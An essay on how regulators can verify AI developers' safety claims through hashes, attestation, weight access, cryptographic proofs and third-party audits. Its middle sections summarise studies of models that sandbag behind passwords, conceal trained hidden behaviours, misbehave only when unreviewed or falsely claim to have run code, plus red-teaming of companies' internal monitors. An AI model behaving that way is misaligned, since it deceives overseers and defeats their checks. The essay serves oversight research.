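Instead of analysing answers, a regulator can identify the weights directly. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If even one number in the weights changes, the code changes completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. The regulator can record the hash of the weights it tested and publish it without revealing the weights.

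The hash alone doesn't prove which model is running. A developer could calculate it from the approved file and then answer customers with another model. Attestation is meant to prevent this. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs a report with a key tied to the hardware. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's records and the hash against the approved one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's technology, explains that without such a report, an operator could run a different program that posed as the legitimate one.

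Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine the safety test and the identity check:

1. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads its encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. A public log stores the statement.
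3. When the model goes into service, the protected area compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model and its score.

The hash needs to come from the test itself. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, assumes that the developer who supplies the reference hash may be dishonest. If the regulator accepted a hash from the developer by email, it might be the hash of the 93% model, and every later check would confirm the wrong model.

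The prototype from Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model at only about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, mainly because it used general-purpose processors. Newer graphics chips have their own protected areas. On a single Nvidia H100, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of speed with one request and less than 3% with 64 at once. But the largest models need many chips working together, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged in April that the technology was better suited to checks on single chips until it covered whole clusters. Several companies already sell attested access to AI models, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

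### What attestation leaves out

A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded weights with the approved hash, along with any other software the hash covers. It shows that the regulator's earlier result concerns the same weights, but doesn't prove that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests.

If the hash covers only the weights, the developer can loosen the system prompt or filters after the test without changing the hash. To prevent this, the chip can also measure the filter program, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Filters that run on other servers need their own reports.

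Routing is harder to verify. A developer could send a tenth of its customers to a cheaper model elsewhere even though it runs version 4.2 on a hundred attested servers and the reports from those servers are all correct. The regulator therefore has to check whether the answers customers receive come with valid reports. If 10% of answers come from somewhere else, a random sample of 29 answers from ordinary accounts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the rules require a valid report for every answer, a single answer without one is a violation, so this check is far more efficient than a statistical test.

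Even then, the customer's connection must end at the server that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a user verified a legitimate server but sent the data to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Schnabl and colleagues propose signing each answer, which would help because the customer could check the answer itself instead of relying on the connection.

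Cryptographers are working on proofs that need no special chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a single commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and then proves that an answer is consistent with it. External filters need a separate commitment. By default the system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation behind an answer, so it can catch a provider that hands the whole request to a cheaper model but not every partial shortcut. It is also still slow, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took about 450 seconds.

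### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers who controlled a server's low-level software got its AMD processor to attest that it was running harmless software while it ran a malicious program. AMD has been issuing fixes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, described a cheap physical attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says such weaknesses exist because the makers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the chips fast.

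These attacks matter more to a regulator than to an ordinary customer. Attestation usually protects a company that rents servers from a cloud provider that has little reason to cheat. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the guarantee depends on trusting that the cloud provider and the chip maker have too little incentive to collude against the user. In a compliance check, the developer being checked may own the servers and have months of unsupervised access to them.

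The regulator can reduce the risk of forged attestation reports by requiring the attested servers to be in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, and by rejecting reports from chips without the latest security fixes. It can also keep running statistical tests from ordinary accounts, since a forged report doesn't change a substitute model's outputs. Attestation is still useful because a developer that serves the wrong model can plausibly blame a configuration error, but would find it hard to explain a forged chip signature as an accident.

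### Slot machines

Gambling regulators have used hashes to check software for decades. In Nevada and many other places, a laboratory examines a slot machine's program before casinos may use it, and the regulator keeps the hash of the approved version. Inspectors then visit casinos, calculate the hash of the program inside a machine and compare it with the approved one. If they differ, the machine goes out of service. If they match, the laboratory's analysis still applies, so the inspector doesn't have to play thousands of games to estimate how often the machine pays out. Similarly, an AI regulator could ask its 1,200 questions once and then check the model's identity as often as it liked.

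Slot machines are easier to inspect than chatbots. An inspector can open the machine that holds the program, and anyone playing on that machine is certainly using that program. A chatbot may run on thousands of servers, and the operator can instantly redirect a customer's next request. An AI inspector would have to choose servers and answers at random and trust the chip's report of what it is running, whereas a gambling inspector can remove the memory.

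Inspectors can also be corrupt. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his inside knowledge to rig slot machines so that they paid out after a particular sequence of coins. An AI regulator should therefore have at least two people independently confirm the reference hash, and publish it so that outsiders can check it too.

### When an update needs a new test

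A casino normally can't install a new version of a slot machine's program until the regulator has approved it. The same rule would be a heavy burden for a chatbot developer that changes something every week. A hash can't separate important changes from trivial ones, because any change produces a completely different hash.

A small update can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on about 1,000 samples of code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the new data, their test detected the change more than half the time. A developer therefore can't assume that an update meant to improve programming won't affect refusals. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with hidden prompts show that behaviour can also change a great deal while the weights stay the same.

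It is probably best to repeat the refusal test whenever the product is no longer the one the developer's claim described. That includes any change to the weights, the system prompt or a filter. If the developer only moves the same software to new servers, an identity test should be enough. This is stricter than the Chinese rule, which requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, but it leaves less to argue about.

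The new test can be smaller than the original if the regulator sends the same fresh questions to the old and new versions. Suppose an update changes a refusal to an answer for 3% of all harmful requests, and an answer to a refusal for 1%, so the model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 93%. About 850 questions would detect the fall nine times out of ten, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The regulator should compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, not the one just before it. Otherwise, four updates that each lowered the refusal rate by half a point could bring it from 95% to 93%, and each would probably pass.

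The regulator can check for unannounced updates by storing a sample of answers from ordinary accounts on the day of approval and repeating the same prompts every month. A significant difference is a good reason to ask the developer what has changed, though it doesn't prove a violation. The developer should be able to release urgent security fixes at once, provided that it tells the regulator the same day and keeps the old version available for comparison.

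## Obtaining or inspecting the weights

A regulator with its own copy of version 4.2's weights can run its 1,200 questions on machines the developer doesn't control, so the developer can't see the questions or change the answers. The copy is also the trusted reference that most identity tests need. The regulator can use it to create as many check questions as it wants, because it can see how the unmanipulated model answers any request.

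Rate limits disappear too, so a test of 30,000 questions should finish within a day on suitable hardware. The weights also make very rare failures easier to measure. Through an API, a regulator would need many thousands of attempts to learn that a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. With the weights, the regulator can calculate the probability of that exact answer in one run by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This probability is a lower limit on the failure rate for that request, since the model could give the same help in other words.

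### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues base their argument on techniques that require more access than sending a model questions and reading its answers. One technique uses gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would shift the output. Gradients can guide an auditor towards inputs that make the model fail, while a black-box tester has to search without them. They help less with chatbots than with image classifiers, because text can't change in tiny steps, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But gradient searches also find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. Such a string would refute a claim that users can't get around the model's refusals, but it would hardly matter for the 95% claim, which is about an average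 over agreed kinds of request.

An auditor can also examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. Testing it with questions can only show that it didn't flatter them in the cases tried. If a classifier can't predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. A regulator could use the same method on a model suspected of recognising tests, by comparing its activations on test questions with those on similar customer requests.

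Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought it back. Fine-tuning therefore helps check a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. It is less informative about a refusal claim, because it can also remove the refusals of a model that really does refuse 95% of harmful requests.

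### What audits with deeper access have found

Since 2024, experiments have given this argument mixed support. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which scored at least 10 percentage points lower on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

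The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also train the models, and got two of the five right.

Training was much better at undoing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, as long as the demonstration came from the test on which the model was underperforming. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof of deception. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do should therefore train it briefly before testing it, but would need better evidence to accuse the developer of hiding something.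 Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that learned to sandbag in some other way.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained not to confess it. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did the auditing and succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text.

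Tools that used the models' internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On other models they made little difference, and one tool meant to push the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. These results only partly weaken the case for access to weights, because the best tool bypasses the chat format, which anyone who runs the weights can do but public chatbots rarely allow. A more capable agent might also make better use of the internal tools.

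A newer method fits the regulator's problem more closely. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave badly only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. The researchers couldn't distinguish these models from honest ones using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each.

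The researchers then trained both kinds of model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small share of the adjustable numbers. When it could change 5% of them, the models that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than the honest ones. If the training changed too few numbers, neither kind learned anything, and if it changed all of them, the difference largely disappeared. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When training changed 10% or less of the adjustable numbers, the model learned to do this far more readily than to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in it.

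Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor must also suspect a particular behaviour and have an honest model, or some unrelated behaviours, for comparison. The auditor may not need the weights, because some companies already let customers fine-tune models through an API, and they could use a modified version of that service.

The evidence favours examining a model's internals when testing for discrimination. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's internal representation of a concept instead of rewording the input. This test often found substantial bias where a black-box test found little.

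Cen and Alur, by contrast, consider full access often unnecessary, though they accept that black-box access isn't always enough. They warn that auditors can't tailor their methods to every system, and argue that auditors can attribute black-box evidence to the system with more certainty than other evidence. The contest at the UK institute supports their claim about attribution, since the internal signs of deception included false alarms. A regulator could reject the 95% claim because the model answered 84 of 1,200 harmful requests, but it would have trouble rejecting the claim on the basis of a suspicious pattern in the activations.

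### What the weights leave out

The weights are only one part of the chatbot that customers use. Suppose version 4.2 alone refuses 80% of harmful requests and a filter blocks three quarters of the rest. Customers then see a refusal rate of 95%, as the developer claimed. A regulator that tested only the weights would measure 80% and wrongly accuse the developer. The regulator needs the filters, the system prompt and any connected tools, such as web search, to reproduce what customers get. It can then also test each part separately, which is useful because the developer could easily remove the filter after approval.

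A developer can change how its service behaves without changing the model's weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an intervention in Anthropic's Fable service that affected requests about developing advanced language models. Customers couldn't see it, and it conflicted with Anthropic's published principle that Claude should make clear when it isn't helping as well as it can. After public criticism, Anthropic changed the system, which now visibly sends requests that trigger a classifier to another model, Opus 4.8. An inspector with only Fable's weights would have found neither the original intervention nor the rerouting.

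The weights also reveal little about how the developer made them, so a regulator still needs records and interviews to check claims about training. It also needs the identity tests and, where available, attestation to confirm that customers get the model in the file.

### Four arrangements

A regulator can gain the benefits of the weights without necessarily taking them away. The main arrangements divide control differently:

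| | Who sees the weights | Who sees the questions | Who could tamper | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the regulator | Regulator and developer | Regulator | Developer, before delivery | Regulator's |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Inspectors and developer | Inspectors, and possibly the developer | Developer, throughout | Developer's |
| Escrow with a third party | Developer, until release | Depends on where the test takes place | Developer, at deposit | Storage only, until release |
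| Evaluation in protected hardware | Developer | Regulator | Anyone who can defeat the chip's protection | Any of the parties' |

### Transfer to the regulator

The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the system prompt, filters and other software that the service uses. The regulator decrypts the weights on machines with no internet connection and records their hash. It then compares the copy's answers with answers from ordinary customer accounts, in case the developer has delivered a safer model than the one it sells. Once the copy passes this check, the regulator can question the model, fine-tune it and examine its activations as it likes.

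The computing is affordable. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a setup of eight Nvidia H100 chips running Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights). Assuming a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the setup costs $24 an hour, and the 1,200-question test should take less than an hour. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest models. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. In practice that means four eight-chip machines, which would cost about $100 an hour.

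Fine-tuning every weight takes more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model would take at least 80 such chips. Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained a small set of extra numbers and left the original weights unchanged, which needs much less memory. Kane and colleagues did the same in their tests of larger models.

Security probably costs more than computing and is harder to estimate. The regulator needs a guarded room, vetted staff and a network that outsiders can't reach, whether it tests one model a year or thirty. Each additional developer's weights make the regulator a more valuable target.

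One fairly cheap safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the system holding the weights, since the weights are far larger than the model's answers. Anthropic has adopted such limits, according to Roy Rinberg, a researcher there. At one byte per parameter, Maverick's weights occupy 400 gigabytes, while 30,000 answers of 300 words each come to about 50 megabytes. A connection limited to one gigabyte a day would easily carry all the answers, but a thief would need more than a year to extract the weights through it. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

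### Inspection on the developer's premises

If the weights stay with the developer, the regulator doesn't create a second copy that could be stolen. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the developer's offices where auditors get unrestricted access. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

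Inspectors might begin by choosing a server at random from those that handle customer requests. They would calculate the hash of its weights with their own software, copy the weights to a machine in the secure room, and load their questions from a device they brought. At the end they would wipe the questions from the machine and take away the graded results. The developer would provide the computing power, and the main risk of theft would be that an inspector takes something out of the room.

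This arrangement protects less against cheating than a transfer does. The developer owns the building, the network and the machine, and could have prepared any of them to record the questions or report a false hash. The inspectors can bring their own sealed machine, though a large model would require a rack of chips.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to rely less on the developer's machines. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out, and the developer commits to those records so that it can't change them later. To limit the amount of repeated computing, inspectors select some records at random and repeat only those computations, in rooms without any outside connection. If the approved weights don't reproduce the recorded answers, the developer has to explain the discrepancy.

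Auditors could also work remotely, through an API that lets them run almost any analysis on the model without copying its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model that they can fully access, then submit the tests to run on the real one. Such an API is hard to make both flexible and safe, because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The regulator also can't keep its tests secret from the developer, who receives all of them.

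### Escrow with a third party

Software contracts commonly use escrow, in which a third party stores a program's source code and gives it to the customer if, say, the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could likewise deposit the weights, system prompt and filters of every version it releases, and the regulator could obtain them under conditions set in advance, such as a failed API test.

A deposit preserves the evidence. Researchers might show in June that the chatbot was answering harmful requests in March. The developer may have replaced the model several times by then, but the regulator can still test the March version. Storage is cheap, and nobody needs to run the model unless a dispute arises.

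Who holds the decryption keys needs more thought than where the weights are stored. If the escrow agent held the only key, a thief would need to break into just one organisation, and if the developer held it, the developer could refuse to open the deposit. A better scheme splits the key into three parts, held by the developer, the agent and the regulator, so that any two of them together can decrypt the weights. The regulator and the agent can then open the deposit without the developer, but neither can read the weights alone.

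A developer could still deposit the wrong file, and nobody would notice until the file was needed. The agent should therefore open a few deposits at random and compare each model's answers with those the regulator collected from ordinary accounts at the time of the deposit. This exposes some weights to the agent, but only for a small share of the deposits.

### Evaluation in protected hardware

Running a test inside a chip's protected area hides the model's weights from the regulator and the test questions from the developer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to AI that helps assess grant applications.

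The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues is the clearest pilot so far of a safety test run this way. At its speed, generating 1,200 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 33 hours, compared with 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics chip. Newer protected chips should remove most of that gap.

Anthropic has sketched a related system to protect its weights and its customers' data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic published the design with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025. A separate server holds the decryption keys and releases them only to a machine whose software matches an approved version. Anthropic is also exploring ways for other parties to check the approved software and run their own key servers. If a regulator ran one of these servers, it could withhold its key from any machine about to load an untested model or filter. Anthropic calls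 the design an early sketch, and it hasn't offered regulators this role.

The arrangement restricts what the regulator can do. If the regulator's test program could output anything, it could output the weights, so the developer will want to inspect the program or limit its output, for instance to a score and the answers that the grader marked as harmful. These restrictions are fine for a planned refusal test, but they hinder open-ended investigation, in which the regulator chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

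Where the machine is kept also matters. noze reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for the H100. A developer that keeps the machine could read the questions and forge the result, and if the regulator keeps it, someone there could attack the chip to steal the weights. A data centre that belongs to neither seems the best choice, although both would then have to trust its owner.

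### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs for test results. A developer could prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieves a stated score, and anyone could check the proof. For the refusal test it might work as follows:

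1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. The regulator sends its 1,200 questions.
3. The developer returns the answers, along with a proof that the committed weights produced them.
4. The regulator checks the proof on an ordinary computer and grades the answers.

The order matters, because a developer that saw the questions first could commit to a model trained on them.

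Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which can handle Llama 4 Maverick. The model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the proving work depends on the smaller number. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system for models with about 30 billion parameters. The times below come from different hardware, so they give only a rough comparison:

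| System | Largest model, in parameters | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion (in this measurement) | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |

Pogorelec reports that proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Using it for every customer request would be far too expensive, but using it for an audit is cheap. If each question and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's limit, one H100 could prove all 1,200 in a little over three hours, for about $10 at $3 an hour. The regulator would receive about 23 gigabytes of proofs and need about seven hours on a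 single processor thread to check them.

The developer also has to spend about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of uses includes letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, so a regulator could send questions from ordinary accounts and later demand proofs for a random selection of the answers.

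But FlashProve doesn't prove enough for a refusal test. According to Solberg, each proof by default covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a shortened answer as a complete one. If a chatbot apologised and then gave half the recipe, the developer could therefore cut the answer off after the apology and have it pass as a refusal. Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including the rule for when to stop.

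Sable has a different weakness because each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal enough to leak a closed model's weights. A test of 1,200 questions stays well below that number, but a test of 30,000 questions to find rare failures exceeds it. The smaller test would cost about $77 at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request.

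Both systems also prove statements about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while chatbots normally use rounded decimals. Song objects that customers don't use this version. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two others scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Solberg didn't measure refusals, but a 1.7-point change in the refusal rate would be nearly as large as the gap between 93% and 95%. The developer could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to customers, or the regulator could test both versions. Song's system checks the ordinary calculations, but has produced complete proofs only for much smaller models.

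A regulator that accepts a weaker guarantee can use proofs that require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a proof that covers one path through the network, which the regulator can verify in about 12 milliseconds. The proof contains the activations and weights along that path, so it discloses part of the model.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, each on a 512-token challenge. Proving took up to 131 seconds, and committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. Because 512 tokens is a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model, a regulator that wants to know how a developer trained a particular version will still need records.

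Software faults are another concern. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as progress towards a tool for checking compliance. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A regulator would want an independent review before approving or rejecting a product based on these proofs.

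Developers have their own reason to adopt the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verifiable answers would also help them detect tampering by insiders.

### Developers' objections

The most serious objection to giving outsiders access to the weights is the risk of theft. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals. This would harm the public as well as the developer, and nobody could undo the harm. Casper and colleagues reply that the right technical, physical and legal safeguards can bring the risk close to that of common existing practices, such as developers giving many of their own employees access to sensitive information. This reply is convincing for inspections on the developer's premises, but less so for transfers to a regulator, whose systems may be less secure than those of a company that has spent years protecting its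 models.

Developers also worry about their trade secrets, including model designs and training methods. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk here too, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Financial auditors routinely see secrets, but they are bound by confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules and supervised by a public board. Without outside legal rules, a developer may have less control over a visiting auditor than over its own staff, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in part. Barring inspectors from working for a competitor for a year or two after an inspection would help, though it would also make them harder to hire.

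Cen and Alur give these concerns more weight and think black-box access balances them well against the need for scrutiny. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, saying there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is also too broad, because querying an audit API cannot rule out that the developer is altering the answers.

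If a regulator forces a developer to hand over a copy of its weights and that copy leaks, the developer could face claims from investors, customers or victims. The law could make the regulator responsible for its own copy and the developer for the original, but investigators may not be able to tell which one leaked. Logging every access to both copies would help, as would avoiding a second copy where the test doesn't need one.

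If a developer claims only that its model refuses certain requests, the objections to obtaining the weights justify testing through ordinary accounts first and leaving the weights with the developer. The objections are much weaker once the regulator has found signs of altered answers. The EU's power to demand weights when an evaluation requires them fits this approach.

### Models whose weights are already public

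When a developer publishes its weights, most of these objections no longer apply. The regulator can download the model, keep its questions secret and run any experiment without permission. Kane and colleagues did this with models from Google and Alibaba. Sable's inability to hide the weights doesn't matter either, and anyone can calculate the commitment from the published file. The file also shows which model the developer released, which would have helped in the dispute over Llama 4's leaderboard score.

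A compliance claim means less when the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the developer's system prompt and filters. If the bare model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the filters raise the rate to 95%, the relevant figure for a public model is 80%. The regulator should also measure how quickly fine-tuning removes the refusals, for instance after 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, because some users will try to remove them this way.

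Companies that offer the model to customers need separate checks, since they may compress it or add different instructions. The regulator also has to test the model before publication for the result to make much difference. It can order a company to stop offering a model that refuses only 93% of harmful requests, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

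## Relying on third-party auditors

Somebody has to read a developer's records and talk to its staff to find out whether it ran the same test ten times and reported the best result, or whether a manager overruled the safety team before release. Testing the chatbot can't show either. Regulators could send their own officials, but Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments to have the expertise, staff and speed for this work. They propose private auditors, either companies or nonprofits, that are independent of the developer. A regulator that relies on these auditors also has to check whether they are telling the truth.

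### What an auditor can check

In the running example, the most useful document is the developer's own record of the test that gave 93%. An auditor who can search the test database may find that record without already knowing it exists. The auditor can also count test runs. If the computing logs show ten runs of the refusal test on version 4.2 and the developer reported one, the auditor can ask for the other nine. A regulator needs that count to correct for selective reporting and can't get it by querying the chatbot.

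Other records help auditors check the other ways the claim could be false. Deployment logs show which version answered customers on a given day and where the developer routed their requests. The change history of the system prompt and filters shows whether someone tightened them just before the regulator's test and loosened them afterwards.

Staff can explain what the records leave out. An engineer may know that the team dropped disguised requests from the test set because those requests lowered the score, even if nobody wrote down the reason. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a company that picks the interviewees can pick people who know little. Employees will speak more freely if the law protects them from retaliation.

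An auditor can also check whether the developer follows the procedures it has promised. If a second person is supposed to review every label in the training data, the auditor can check who signed off on a sample of them. If software is supposed to catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company, the auditor can try to get past it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this at two companies. According to METR's list of its own work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, an exercise it published in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Customers could not have run these tests, because the systems monitor the companies' internal use of AI.

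An auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received non-public evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic provided the answers and interviews specifically for the review. An auditor checking a claim should give more weight to documents that predate the audit, but the relevant documents may not exist. If a developer never tested its model on disguised requests, for example, the auditor will find no results for them.

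### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Each audit team had to include four members with relevant degrees and renew its certificate every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

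In practice, the regulator considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that said they had paid for an audit gave an average price of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements.

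The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
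| Fee | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor did. They never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. Near the end of the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

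Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low figure. The gap between reported and actual pollution was widest for particulates, fine particles that harm the lungs. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did.

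The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also lower in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

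Plants knew the date of each audit and could run their filters that day, while the back-checks came as a surprise, so the plants may have misled honest auditors under the old rules. But announced visits can't explain most of the difference, because plants under the new rules also knew the dates, and false reports were far rarer there.

The experiment tested the new rules only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. If a plant can choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business, whatever the back-checks find. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay an auditor more than the official fee. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its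 own in the second year.

Auditors seem to have become more honest because they could lose the work if the back-checks exposed them. Higher pay alone probably wasn't the cause. The fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who hadn't been taking the measurements had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take them, and so earned less on average by becoming honest.

### A market with few developers and few auditors

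The conflict of interest exists in AI too. Suppose five auditors are qualified to check the 95% claim. Four are honest and use the 1,200-question test, and one will pass anything. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick the lenient one and get its 93% model passed every time. If the regulator picks the auditor at random, the model passes 28% of the time, because it has a 20% chance of getting the lenient auditor and, if it gets an honest one, a 10% chance of passing by luck.

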